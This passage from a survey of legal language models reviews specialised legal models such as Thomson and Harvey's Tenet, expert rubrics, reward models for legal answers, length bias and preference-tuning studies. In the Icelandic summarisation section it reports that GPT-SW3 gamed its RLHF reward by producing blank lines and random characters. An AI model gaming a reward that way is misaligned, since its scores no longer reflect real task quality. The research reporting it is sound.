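Newer legal models do much better. LegalOne-8B, built on the much more recent Qwen3, scored 65.1% on LexRubric, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 56.4% but behind seven other general models. On the 117 questions that every model found hard, it scored 36.7% and fell to twelfth place, behind GPT-5.2 at 40.1%. *ChJGBench* (2026) found LegalOne-8B competitive on criminal judgments but often behind general models on civil and administrative ones.

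Narrowly specialised models can still outperform general ones. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) reports an average score of 0.68 for a model trained only for labour law, compared with 0.61 for the best general model and 0.29 for the best earlier legal model. However, the general models tested included GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, which were already old, so the advantage may not hold against current ones. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, a newly trained legal model also beat the general models on the measure of legal content, by 0.689 to 0.644.

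None of these rankings isolates the effect of legal training, because the models also differ in size, age and general ability. A better test compares a legal model with the model its developers started from, which the Thomson report makes possible. On LegalBench, Thomson scored 82.3 and the original Qwen3.5 scored 78.8. But Snowdon, a version of Qwen3.5 that researchers had retrained only to change its values, scored 82.8, so Thomson's improvement need not have come from legal training. Across all the report's legal tests, Thomson averaged 78.4, Qwen3.5 73.3 and Snowdon 72.7. This is much better evidence of a benefit, although the gain could have come from any stage of Thomson's training, not just continued pretraining.

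Developers have to repeat the legal training to keep any such benefit as general models improve. Training SaulLM took more than 160,000 GPU hours, and the model it started from was out of date within a couple of years. The text collection and training recipe stay useful longer, because developers can use them to train a newer model.

Confidentiality alone doesn't justify legal training, though it is a common argument for specialised models. Stammbach notes that material a public defender sends to a commercial model could lose its legal protection and become subject to disclosure, which favours small models that run in-house. An office can also avoid that risk by running an open general model on its own machines. The case for legal training is stronger where hardware is limited. *LegalOne* (2026) reports that its 1.7-billion-parameter version performed about as well on legal tests as the general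 Qwen3-8B, which is nearly five times its size.

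## Commercial legal models: Thomson Reuters' Thomson and Harvey's case-law model

Thomson Reuters launched its legal model Thomson in August 2026. The company owns Westlaw and the legal guidance service Practical Law, and it employs around 1,500 attorney-editors. No open project has these resources. Harvey, a legal software company backed by OpenAI, instead had OpenAI train a case-law model for it in 2024. Most of the evidence about both models comes from the companies that built or sold them.

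### The base model and the cost

Thomson Reuters built Thomson by further training Snowdon, a model that a laboratory founded by the company and Imperial College London had made from the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, according to Chen and colleagues in the technical report that the company promised at the launch and has since published. This explains why *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) names Imperial's Snowdon as the starting point, while LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) names Qwen 3.5.

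Snowdon took about 210 GPU-hours, compared with about 88,000 for Thomson. The researchers found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that separated politically sensitive prompts from neutral ones, and edited the model's parameters to suppress it. They then used DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer followed a published constitution, a document setting out how the model should behave. They wanted to make Snowdon politically neutral, but it also became worse at legal research.

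Chen and colleagues report that the final training run cost under $450,000, at about $5 per GPU-hour, and that the whole project cost about $40 million. The larger figure also covers staff, lawyers, suppliers and earlier experiments, and Gillin (2026), in *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work*, reports that the company spent it over two years. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* instead describes the $40 million as the cost of three months' training. A competitor who copied the method might avoid some of the experiments but would still need the lawyers and the documents.

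### Choosing the data

According to Kardos-Nyheim, Thomson Reuters has used less than 10% of its content in continued pretraining, and chose that content for its measured effect on the model rather than for "relevance in the abstract". Thomson Reuters and DatologyAI, a data-curation company, selected 200 billion tokens from a pool of more than 19 trillion public and private tokens. About a third came from company documents, a third from rewritten versions of those documents, and a third from general text included to limit forgetting.

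Repeated experiments on a model of Thomson's size would have cost too much, so DatologyAI experimented on models with about 8 billion parameters, using public text in place of the private archive. To find useful tests, it first scored twelve versions of another model, saved at different points in training, and checked which scores rose steadily as training went on. Fewer than a third of the tasks showed a strong relationship between score and training progress. The rest were too noisy to show reliably whether a new batch of documents had helped.

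In a customer case study, DatologyAI claims that 100 billion curated tokens raised an earlier 8-billion-parameter model's LegalBench score by 5%. It also claims that later tuning produced more than 2.5 times its previous gain on Thomson Reuters's private tests. The second claim is hard to interpret without the underlying scores, because the gain could have grown from one point to 2.6 or from ten points to 26.

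Chen and colleagues show a dense court opinion about prison transfers rewritten as a case study with headings, questions and answers. The rewrite makes the rule and the ruling easier to find, but it reduces the citations to the most important case names, dropping the court and date that show a case's authority. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic text can contain invented material and plan to reduce this in the next version.

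For preference tuning, the team trained models on different mixtures of datasets and used an optimisation program to choose which mixture to try next. The best mixture for a 35-billion-parameter model worked less well for the large model than one the team had chosen by hand, so they had to finish the search at full size. Surprisingly, mixtures with more of Black's Law Dictionary tended to score lower on understanding contracts, although the dictionary never made up more than about 0.1% of the mixture, so it may not have been the cause.

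### How lawyers' judgement became a training signal

Kardos-Nyheim writes that experts "do not produce training data, but a standard". Senior practitioners worked full-time for months on rubrics for difficult research questions, where a good answer might need fifteen components and a plausible one might have nine. Each rubric item had to be specific enough for a lawyer outside the niche to apply.

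One question was whether an accountant who settles a price dispute in a merger governed by Delaware law acts as an expert or an arbitrator. The team preferred a rubric item that required the answer to explain that an expert may decide only a specific factual dispute within the expert's field. They rejected one that required only a description of the difference between the two roles.

In the company's research test, a model judge checks the answer against each item and gives 1 for full coverage and 0.5 for partial coverage. An answer that fully covers nine of fifteen required items and misses the rest scores 9/15, or 0.60. Helpful but optional items count only when the answer includes them, so including two would raise the score to 11/17, or about 0.65.

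The company also recruited lawyers straight from commercial practice, because clients' priorities often differ from those taught in textbooks. Kardos-Nyheim's example is an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. In most commercial contracts, the parties negotiate it hard and often enforce it, so a reviewer should treat it as important. In a confidentiality agreement, they usually neither negotiate nor enforce it, and the exceptions to the duty of confidentiality matter more, so a model that flags both clauses as equally urgent wastes the lawyer's time.

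Preferences seem well suited to teaching this distinction because it is about what deserves a client's attention, which lawyers rarely find in a statute or precedent. They seem less suited to teaching whether the indemnity is enforceable, because that depends on legal authority and not on what experienced lawyers tend to worry about.

Qualified lawyers also spent thousands of hours choosing between model answers. The company specified the client's position, the jurisdiction and the stage of the matter, and asked which answer served the client better. Without those details, the labels could contradict each other, because a buyer's lawyer and a seller's lawyer may have good reason to prefer different drafts.

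In the legal preference pairs that Chen and colleagues describe, however, a model or a program usually chooses the preferred answer. In one method, a model writes a question that a company document answers, several models try to answer it, and a judge with access to the document compares the results. This is better than the procedure described for SaulLM, whose judge had no source text to check against. But the document may be out of date. If it predates the repeal of the by-law on vehicles in the park, the judge will favour the old rule.

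Another method takes its preference labels from a court's own reasoning. A model maps the facts, issues and rules in an opinion and the links between them. In one opinion, prosecutors had allegedly directed a police investigation before any indictment, and the court had to decide whether they had qualified immunity, which protects officials who have not violated clearly established law. The preferred answer lists the rules the court applied to this issue and its facts, while the rejected answer lists rules the court used for other issues in the same opinion, such as when a local government is liable.

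I think this is the most promising of the methods for teaching legal reasoning, because the label depends on which authorities the court used rather than on a rater's taste. But it teaches only which rules are relevant, not how they lead to the result, and a mistake in the map produces a wrong label.

After the first round of DPO, the model's scores rose in all eight groups of professional tests, including a relative gain of 4.7% in legal reasoning. Its coding and writing scores each fell by about 3%.

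In the reinforcement learning that followed, model judges scored answers from 1 to 7 on several criteria and combined the scores with a geometric mean. Three 7s and a 1 give 4.3, compared with an ordinary average of 5.5, so high scores on other criteria can't easily make up for one serious fault. The criteria for general legal questions include doctrinal accuracy and sound use of authority. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a judge without search tools cannot reliably verify correctness, so they used separate rewards based on citation and source checks for that. They also rewarded the model for finding pairs of paragraphs in which one overrules the other, a task with checkable answers.

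All of this depends on lawyers applying similar standards. Kardos-Nyheim cites LEXam, a legal reasoning benchmark on which three experts scored the same answers out of ten and reached a kappa of only 0.49, weighted to penalise large disagreements more heavily. Thomson Reuters trained its annotators on worked examples and measured their agreement continuously. When agreement fell, it checked the task's instructions for faults before blaming the annotators. Kardos-Nyheim thinks any remaining disagreement usually means that the question is contested. The French study suggests more caution about that conclusion, since one of its annotators was more lenient than the other.

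### The factuality result

Thomson Reuters reports as its main result that Thomson scored 0.83 for factuality, against 0.65 and 0.68 for two unnamed frontier models. Hron and Schwarz (2026) explain in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* that the test used 53 legal research questions written by the company's experts. Thomson searched Westlaw and Practical Law, while the other two models searched the open web.

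The scoring has four steps:

1. A model breaks the research report into separate factual claims.
2. A program retrieves the sources that the report cites in the same paragraph as each claim.
3. A model judge gives the claim 1 if the sources support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. An unsupported claim can still earn credit if it follows from claims that the judge has already verified.
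4. The program averages the scores.

A report with seven supported claims, two partly supported and one unsupported would score 8/10, or 0.80. This scoring method penalizes invented citations and misdescribed cases, which are serious faults in legal work. But it doesn't test whether a source is still in force or binds the court, so an answer that accurately cited the repealed park by-law would get full marks.

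The headline comparison cannot isolate the effect of training, because the models searched different material. The scoring may also have favoured Thomson slightly, because the evaluators leave out any cited source they cannot retrieve, which happens more often with web pages than with the company's own databases.

Chen and colleagues also report a fairer comparison, in which every model used the same research software and tools. The scores for legal research were:

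| Model | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, the original model | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Snowdon | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Thomson | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Thomson no longer leads on factuality, where the original Qwen does slightly better without any of the company's training. The improvement from Snowdon's 0.71 to Thomson's 0.83, which Chen and colleagues emphasise, recovered most but not all of what the change of values had lost. Thomson scored below Qwen even though the team had used the same factuality judge to choose winners for some of Thomson's preference pairs. With 53 questions, differences of two or three points could easily be chance.

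Thomson Reuters (2026) claims in its press release that its training produces gains that access to the content alone does not. The factuality scores don't support this claim. It is plausible for completeness, which rose from Qwen's 0.82 to 0.87, and more convincing for long tasks, since Thomson scored 85.7 on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark and Qwen scored 70.6.

At launch, Hron and Schwarz ranked Thomson first on the hard legal questions of PRBench, a test of professional reasoning, with 0.352 to GPT-5.5's 0.333. These scores are not directly comparable, because Thomson used extra computation to answer while GPT-5.5 ran without its reasoning mode. With a single attempt at each question, Thomson scored 0.316.

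One of the company's internal tests measures how a model treats legal authority by telling it to rely on an overruled precedent and checking whether it refuses. Chen and colleagues average the results with those of a test on spotting missing facts, which they also report separately, so the overruled-precedent scores can be calculated if the two tests count equally. On that assumption, Thomson scored about 63%, compared with 81% for Qwen and 99% for Claude Opus 4.8. Snowdon scored about 33%, so here too the later training recovered only part of the lost performance. For a lawyer, this weakness may matter more than a few points of completeness.

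The legal research comparison also leaves out Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than the GPT-5.4 in the table. Chen and colleagues include both in a separate chart of cost against performance on two legal tasks.

### What lawyers preferred

Thomson Reuters also ran a blind test in which 35 attorney editors wrote 3,035 tasks, about two-thirds of them legal. For each task, they compared an answer from Thomson with one from an OpenAI or Anthropic model. On legal tasks, they preferred Thomson's answer 54–64% of the time, depending on the rival model, and the rival's answer 26–33% of the time. Thomson again had access to the legal databases, while its rivals had web search.

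The editors also rated each answer separately on a 100-point scale. Thomson led by 5 to 10 points in completeness and 6 to 9 in usefulness, but in legal soundness it ranged from 1.2 points behind to 2.4 ahead. The editors apparently chose Thomson because its answers were more complete and useful, not because they were more legally sound. A model trained on such choices would learn more about completeness than about legal soundness.

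Chen and colleagues compared the full system with a "Model Only" version that had no tools. On legal tasks, the editors preferred the full system 41% of the time and the "Model Only" version 40%. But the full system beat a version that had only news search by 57% to 24%. The two results are hard to reconcile. If the first is reliable, a preference test can fail to show the value of searching legal sources, perhaps because raters don't check every citation.

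Few outsiders have tested the model. The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reports assessments by two academics whom the company quoted at the launch. Jonathan Choi, of Washington University School of Law, asked Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude questions from a corporate tax class. All three answered correctly, but Choi preferred Thomson's answers overall, citing their links to treatises. Samuel Dahan, who directs legal AI labs at Queen's and Cornell, found Thomson's citations "generally competitive" with those of leading models.

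### Harvey's case-law model

OpenAI announced its custom model for Harvey in April 2024. OpenAI says the training added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data, a twentieth of the amount in Thomson's continued pretraining. Lawyers who compared its answers with GPT-4's preferred the custom model 97% of the time. That is a far larger margin than Thomson achieved, but GPT-4 was a much weaker baseline. The figure also measures lawyers' preferences, not whether the cited cases supported the answers.

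The custom model's advantage didn't last. According to Sacra's investor report *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, four general models released in early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) beat it on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's own benchmark. Harvey then dropped its model and began sending different tasks to different outside models. This explanation of the decision comes from Sacra rather than Harvey.

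In August 2026 Harvey returned to training its own model and announced Tenet. Harvey and the AI infrastructure company Fireworks built it by training Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for long legal tasks. Legaltech News' *Harvey Introduces Tenet, Its First Post-Trained AI Model for Legal* (2026) reports that Tenet was competitive with leading general models in Harvey's own tests. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that Harvey designed Tenet to replace the models of OpenAI, one of Harvey's investors.

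It is hard to tell how much the legal training contributed, because Harvey also improved the software that runs the model. Kimi K3 was already a strong starting point. Unmodified, it scored 83.7 on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark in Chen and colleagues' tests, close to Thomson's 85.7 and Claude Opus 4.8's 86.9.

### Whether to own a legal model

The main argument in Thomson Reuters' *Why we built Thomson LLM* is that owning a model gives a company control. The owner decides how the model behaves, where it runs and how it protects clients' data, and doesn't depend on another company's plans or prices.

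Training can also save money when the volume of work is high. Chen and colleagues found that Thomson averaged 71.9 across four groups of tests with a single answer. Qwen scored 71.2 when it wrote three drafts and combined them, at about four times the cost. Thomson Reuters is first using Thomson for this kind of high-volume work, as the default model for bulk document review in CoCounsel, its legal assistant. Gillin reports that CoCounsel will still use other companies' models where they do better. Thomson could also bring in revenue, since the company told LawNext that it is open to licensing the model directly.

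The main argument against ownership is Harvey's experience, which showed that a general model can overtake a specialised one within a year or so. Kardos-Nyheim replies that Thomson Reuters has changed Thomson's base model many times and will keep doing so. Each new version has to improve on its new base enough to justify the cost. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* doubts that the current improvement is large enough to persuade customers.

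The company's own tests also support the cheaper option of connecting an in-house general model to a good legal database, since Qwen's citations were as reliable as Thomson's when both had the same tools. I think the database is worth more to Thomson Reuters than the model. Anyone can download Qwen, but after the ruling against Ross, competitors have good reason not to copy Westlaw's headnotes.

Law firms have no archive on that scale, but Kardos-Nyheim argues that their advantage is the judgement their lawyers have built up over years of practice. Editors at Thomson Reuters use similar judgement when they reject an authority or narrow a proposition before publication, and they almost never write down why. A record of those decisions would be valuable training data because, unlike a preference pair, it would include the reason for each choice.

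## Can a reward model tell which legal answer is better?

If a reward model prefers the wrong legal answers, training makes those answers more probable. Two teams have tested how well reward models judge legal answers, and both named their test LegalRewardBench. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the overall quality of answers to questions about Chinese law. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) uses criminal law from the Australian state of Victoria to test whether a reward model favours answers that keep to the supplied sources, and refusals when those sources are insufficient.

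In both tests, accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model picks the answer labelled better. Guessing gives 50%.

### From a legal question to a preference pair

Huang and colleagues' benchmark has 1,331 pairs from 41 kinds of task, at five levels: knowledge, understanding, analysis, decision and writing. Each question has a reference answer, which the team treats as correct. About 30 models answered the questions, and the team built the pairs in four steps:

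1. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question, based on its reference answer.
2. A formula scored the answers to three tasks (reciting statutes and two kinds of sentence prediction), and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the rest against the rubrics.
3. The team paired answers whose scores differed by at least 10%, provided that the better one ranked in the top half.
4. A master's student in law compared the two answers, and the team kept the pair only if the student preferred the same one as the automatic scorer.

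Five students spent 560 hours on the last step. They agreed with the automatic scorer on about 80% of pairs, so this step probably removed about one pair in five.

In one exam question, a government bureau has fined a company 70,000 yuan and the company doesn't pay. The rubric requires three points: the bureau should send a written demand, add 3% of the fine for each day of delay up to the amount of the fine, and apply to a court within three months if the company neither challenges the decision nor complies. The winning answer gives the 3% rate and the cap, while the losing answer says only that the daily addition is generally limited to "a specified proportion". Neither mentions the three-month limit, so an official who relied on the winning answer could still miss the deadline.

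The team asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering, except in writing tasks. But under the guidelines, the students were to judge mainly by the final answer and compare the reasoning only when the answers were close in quality. An answer that reaches the right result by a bad argument will therefore usually rank above a well-argued answer with the wrong result.

### Large general models did best

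Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest accuracy, at 86.85%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 (85.01%) and GPT-5.5 (83.66%). These general models read both answers and write a verdict. The nine models trained as reward models scored between 62.58% and 78.25%. Some also write verdicts, while others give each answer a single number.

Huang and colleagues suggest that preferences learned from general data hardly transfer to law, but model size is a simpler explanation for much of the gap, since all nine purpose-trained models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Judging by their names, seven of them started from general models that the team also tested. Six of the seven beat their starting model, usually by 1.5 to 3.5 points. General preference training therefore seems to help models compare legal answers, but not enough to make up for being much smaller.

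Legal training did not improve judging overall. With both models running without a reasoning mode, LegalOne-8B, the Chinese legal model that answered LexRubric questions well, scored 74.68% as a judge, while Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size and family, scored 76.60%. LegalOne was better at judging knowledge (83.5% to 75.5%) but much worse at judging legal writing (54.8% to 71.4%).

The team also trained its own reward models on about 39,000 pairs of legal answers that GPT-5.2 labelled using reference answers. Starting from Qwen3-8B, a version that wrote verdicts improved from 75.69% to 78.96%, but a version that gave only a number fell to 72.95%. Both versions improved on the older Qwen2.5-7B. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should generally use a strong existing model rather than train their own. *LexReward* (2026) trains reward models for Chinese law on separate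 rubrics for each aspect of quality.

Higher accuracy on LegalRewardBench seems to make a reward model more useful. The team had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write four answers to each of 100 questions from two other legal benchmarks, and ten reward models each picked the answer they rated highest. Their ranking on this task almost matched their ranking on LegalRewardBench. The gains were modest, though. The best reward model raised the average score from 51.0 to 54.3, and the worst lowered it slightly.

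### What a reference answer adds

Giving the judge the reference answer helped all five models tested this way. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 86.85% to 91.81%, GPT-5.2 from 80.54% to 88.73%, and Qwen3-14B from 77.84% to 86.14%. With the reference, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, came close to Opus without it. The table shows the results for Opus at each level and how often two people agreed in a blind check.

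| Level | Example task | Pairs | Two people agreed | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Recite a statute | 306 | 76.2% | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| Understanding | Put the events of a case in order | 228 | 70.0% | 81.4% | 90.1% |
| Analysis | Identify the disputed issue | 377 | 64.7% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Decision | Predict a prison sentence | 296 | 76.2% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
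| Writing | Draft an indictment | 124 | 96.2% | 82.7% | 85.5% |

These gains partly reflect how the team made the labels. The annotators wrote the rubrics from the reference answers, so giving a judge the reference also gives it the basis for the rubrics. This is clearest in sentence prediction, which supplies 137 of the 296 decision pairs. In one case, a man had run an unlicensed clinic despite three earlier penalties, and the reference sentence was 16 months. The scoring formula deducts a point for each month of error, so a prediction of 18 months scores 98 and one of 30 months scores 86. A judge given the reference can pick the better prediction by subtraction, without assessing which sentence the law supports, and the formula doesn't test that either.

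Reference answers helped less on tasks with many acceptable answers, such as drafting an indictment, where a good answer can differ from the reference. Excluding knowledge tasks, where Opus had little room to improve, its gains were smallest in analysis and writing. On writing tasks, references lowered accuracy by about 3 points for GPT-4o and about 5 points for Kimi K2.5.

Research outside law shows a similar pattern. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found that reference answers raised the average accuracy of 11 model judges from 72.3% to 79.1%. Much of the benefit depended on telling the judges exactly how to use the reference, since earlier prompts that only included one reached at most 74.8%. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that references helped on questions with a single answer, but that in news summarisation,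 adding a correct reference summary undid most of the benefit of showing the judge the source.

A judge model may also ignore the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in reference answers that contradicted what models had learned in training, and found that judge models often failed to follow them. The swaps were artificial, but an amended statute creates a similar conflict when the reference answer is based on the new text and the judge model was trained mostly on the old one.

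Huang and colleagues also tried having the judge write its own rubric before comparing the answers, as a cheaper substitute for reference answers. This made little difference to most models and lowered Kimi K2.5's accuracy by almost 9 points. The researchers suggest that such rubrics tend to be generic, stressing clarity and completeness over the specific legal issue.

### Pairs that people disagree about

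For the blind check, people independently compared 5% of the pairs. They agreed on 79.2% overall, counting ties as disagreement, but on only 64.7% at the analysis level. The 64.7% is a raw percentage, not a kappa, so it isn't corrected for chance agreement. It is also imprecise, since 5% of the analysis pairs is only about 19, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

Even so, Opus matched the analysis labels 87% of the time, which is odd because people matched each other less often. One possible reason is that most labels began as Gemini's scores, and other large models may favour the same answers. High accuracy here means agreement with Gemini and one student, and a second lawyer might have chosen differently. The 96.2% agreement on writing needs similar caution because, under the guidelines, annotators received Gemini's reasons for its scores on those long tasks.

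Huang and colleagues' filters also removed many of the questions on which lawyers would disagree. In the case of the man in the motorised wheelchair, one answer might apply the scooter ruling to him, and another might distinguish it because he cannot walk. If both argued well, Gemini might give them similar scores, and the team would never pair them. If the scores differed, the pair could stay in the benchmark only if the one student who checked it happened to prefer the answer Gemini scored higher. The French annotation study, by contrast, kept its disputed pairs.

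Removing them makes sense if the aim is a dependable answer key. But during training, a reward model also has to compare answers that are close in quality, and it is probably less accurate on those than the benchmark suggests. Huang and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "legal preference" they mean people's preferences between responses to legal queries, not the inclinations that concern legal theory or litigation.

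### Knowing when to decline

Franzone and colleagues started from 100 questions that experts had written about the Victorian Criminal Charge Book, a manual for judges who direct juries. Each question came with the passage that answers it. In the answerable version, the team placed this passage among nine others. In the unanswerable version, they removed it and everything else on the same topic, and used ten passages that did not contain the answer. They chose the surrounding passages in three ways (at random, by shared keywords, or by similar meaning), so each question had six versions.

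Four models then answered all six versions, producing 2,400 responses. When the question was unanswerable, the models correctly declined to answer 95% of the time if the passages were random, but only about 74% of the time if the passages looked relevant. Lawyers often face the harder situation, because a search for the scooter ruling will return other decisions about vehicles and parks even if the ruling itself is missing.

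Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the responses. When the question was unanswerable, a refusal beat any attempted answer, even a correct one. When it was answerable, an attempt beat a refusal. If both responses attempted an answer, the model compared them first on how well the passages supported them, then on whether the conclusion was correct, and then on completeness. Because support came before correctness, an answer that faithfully followed an outdated passage could beat a correct answer with less support.

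This produced 1,220 pairs. In 957 of them (78%), the label depends only on whether the model should have answered, while correctness decided the label in just 56. The benchmark therefore mainly tests judgment about when to answer, which is useful but only a small part of legal reasoning. No lawyer checked the labels, although 92% stayed the same when the team rebuilt the pairs using three other models as judges.

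### How length distorts the lesson

Refusals in these pairs averaged about 11 tokens, and attempted answers about 94 to 104. A reward model that always preferred the longer response would be right on roughly 64% of the pairs that compare an answer with a refusal, without using the sources.

The scoring method can create the opposite bias. Most of the reward models here were ordinary language models, which scored each response by the probability they assigned to it. Suppose a model gives each token of a 10-token refusal a probability of 0.5, and each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.8. The refusal's total log probability is 10 × ln 0.5, or −6.9, and the answer's is 100 × ln 0.8, or −22.3. The refusal scores higher only because it is shorter. Averaging over tokens reverses the ranking, giving the refusal −0.69 and the answer −0.22. Franzone and colleagues used averages when testing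 on the legal pairs, but DPO still sums the log probabilities over the whole response during training.

To reduce the difference in length, they had a model, Ministral-8B, rewrite the short responses. It expanded winning refusals to two or three sentences explaining what was missing. Where a refusal had lost to a good answer, it replaced the refusal with a confident answer written without the sources. The team then trained Ministral-8B itself with DPO on different sets of pairs:

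| Training pairs | Accuracy on rewritten legal pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| General pairs about using sources | 67.6% |
| Original legal pairs | 61.9% |
| General and original legal pairs | 66.0% |
| Rewritten legal pairs | 81.8% |
| General and rewritten legal pairs | 84.9% |

Franzone and colleagues attribute the large gains to balancing the answers' lengths, but the rewriting changed more than length. The same model, following the same instructions, rewrote both the training and the test pairs, so the trained reward model may have learned to recognise that style. The rewriting also removed most of the refusals that had been rejected answers. A model could therefore learn from the legal pairs that a refusal is nearly always the preferred answer, regardless of what the sources contain. The general pairs provide a partial check, because in some of them the rejected answer is a needless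 refusal, and the model trained on both sets got 93% of those right.

Results on American law suggest that some of the improvement is real. The original Ministral-8B answered "yes" to almost every yes-or-no question about US housing statutes, and training raised its accuracy on these questions from 54.2% to 70.4%. On bar exam questions it gained only 4.3 points, which could be chance with 117 questions. Two Qwen models gained less than 3 points on either test.

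Practising lawyers also appear to favour longer answers. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers compared answers to 30 tasks from Harvey's BigLaw Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers under instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers preferred the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time, but it was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. The team therefore generated new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones. When 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs, their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

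Yang and colleagues estimate the effect with a simple model. If $L$ is the advantage from being longer and $Q$ is the advantage from everything else, then:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $L = 0.133$, which leaves $Q = 0.070$. About two-thirds of the excellent answers' original advantage was therefore associated with length. This is not necessarily a bias, because a longer answer may cover an exception that matters to the client, and rewriting the weaker answers may also have improved them.

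Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher-level answer in 89.0% of the original pairs, compared with 66.9% for the lawyers. Always picking the longer answer would have scored 99.3%, so this result doesn't show that the model is a better judge of legal work than the lawyers.

Rubrics did not solve the problem. When lawyers scored the answers against BigLaw Bench's rubrics, the higher-level answer scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The two answers earned the same points in about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual rubric items.

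Huang and colleagues' winning answers are also longer, averaging 643 compared with 482 for the losing answers. At the decision level, the winning answers are nearly twice as long. The prompt instructs judges not to let length influence them, but Huang and colleagues report no score for a rule that always picks the longer answer, so it is hard to tell how much length contributes to the accuracy figures.

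Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify even a slight preference for longer answers, according to research that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews. In one study the paper cites, two corrections for length weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that recent reward models can overcorrect and penalise longer answers to school maths questions. In law, such a penalty could favour an answer that states only the general rule over one that also includes the exception.

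## What tuning on preferences and checkable answers changes in a legal model

A reward model that ranks answers well is useful only if training on its scores improves the model that writes the answers. Several teams have tried this training on legal tasks, rewarding different things, from word choice to correct citations. The trained models usually improved most on whatever the teams rewarded.

### Preference tuning on Icelandic court summaries

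*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson, 2025) tested whether preference tuning helps models summarise rulings of Iceland's Supreme Court. The researchers used GPT-SW3, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained largely on Nordic languages, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained mostly on English. They continued pretraining both models on about 5,100 rulings and instruction-tuned them on about 2,000 rulings paired with lawyers' summaries. They then applied DPO to both models and RLHF only to GPT-SW3, because RLHF needed more computing power.

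The summaries in the preference pairs came from the model with the best ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with the lawyer's summary. The paper doesn't say who or what decided which summary in a pair was better. The first RLHF runs failed because GPT-SW3 learned to write blank lines, random characters and half-finished words, which the reward model scored highly. Rescaling the rewards made training stable.

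An attorney with more than five years' experience then scored summaries of 25 rulings from 1 to 5:

| Summary by | ROUGE-1 | Quality of Icelandic | Legal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | – | 4.96 | 4.80 |
| GPT-SW3, instruction tuning only | 0.283 | 4.04 | 2.68 |
| GPT-SW3 with RLHF | 0.269 | 3.96 | 2.56 |
| GPT-SW3 with DPO | 0.338 | 3.24 | 1.96 |
| Llama 2, instruction tuning only | 0.306 | 2.92 | 2.04 |
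| Llama 2 with DPO | 0.314 | 2.88 | 2.52 |

According to the abstract, preference tuning improved legal accuracy but not the general quality of the Icelandic. However, accuracy scores rose in only one of three comparisons. Llama 2 gained 0.48 points from DPO, while GPT-SW3 lost 0.12 with RLHF and 0.72 with DPO. The Llama 2 gain is also uncertain, because the DPO version had one round of instruction tuning and the version without DPO apparently had five. Two more lawyers ranked the summaries, but for only five of the rulings.

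GPT-SW3 with DPO had the highest word overlap and the lowest legal accuracy, so its wording had moved closer to the lawyers' but it did not get the law right more often. The attorney found that the models generally identified the subject of a case and the court's decision but often missed the arguments and statutes behind the decision. Some summaries also confused the parties, for example by describing a claimant as asking the court to dismiss his own claim.

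### Separate rewards for style, content and reasoning

*LexReward*, the project that trains reward models for Chinese law, scores three aspects of an answer separately:

- **Style** compares the text with 1,000 real Chinese judgments on five measures: legal terms, subjective words, conjunctions, sentence length and common phrases. A program does this without looking at the question.
- **Element** covers the subjects, facts, statutes and decisions in the answer. A judge model scores each from 0 to 1 without seeing a reference answer, and the reward is the average.
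- **Chain** covers the order, completeness, correctness and non-redundancy of the reasoning steps. If the task prescribes the steps, a program checks for them. Otherwise a judge model does the scoring.

Suppose the question is whether the woman who rode her scooter through the park on 12 March must pay the fine. A model answers that the council may fine her "under the relevant law" because she rode a scooter through the park in March, that a scooter is a vehicle, and that she must pay. With illustrative scores based on the published criteria, the answer might fare like this:

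| Reward | Reasons for the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Sentences much shorter than in real judgments, other measures typical | −1.26 |
| Element | Subjects 0.9; facts 0.6, as the exact date is missing; statutes 0.1, as no law is named; decision 0.9 | 0.625 |
| Chain | Completeness 0.5, as nothing explains why a scooter is a vehicle; the other three 1.0 | 0.875 |

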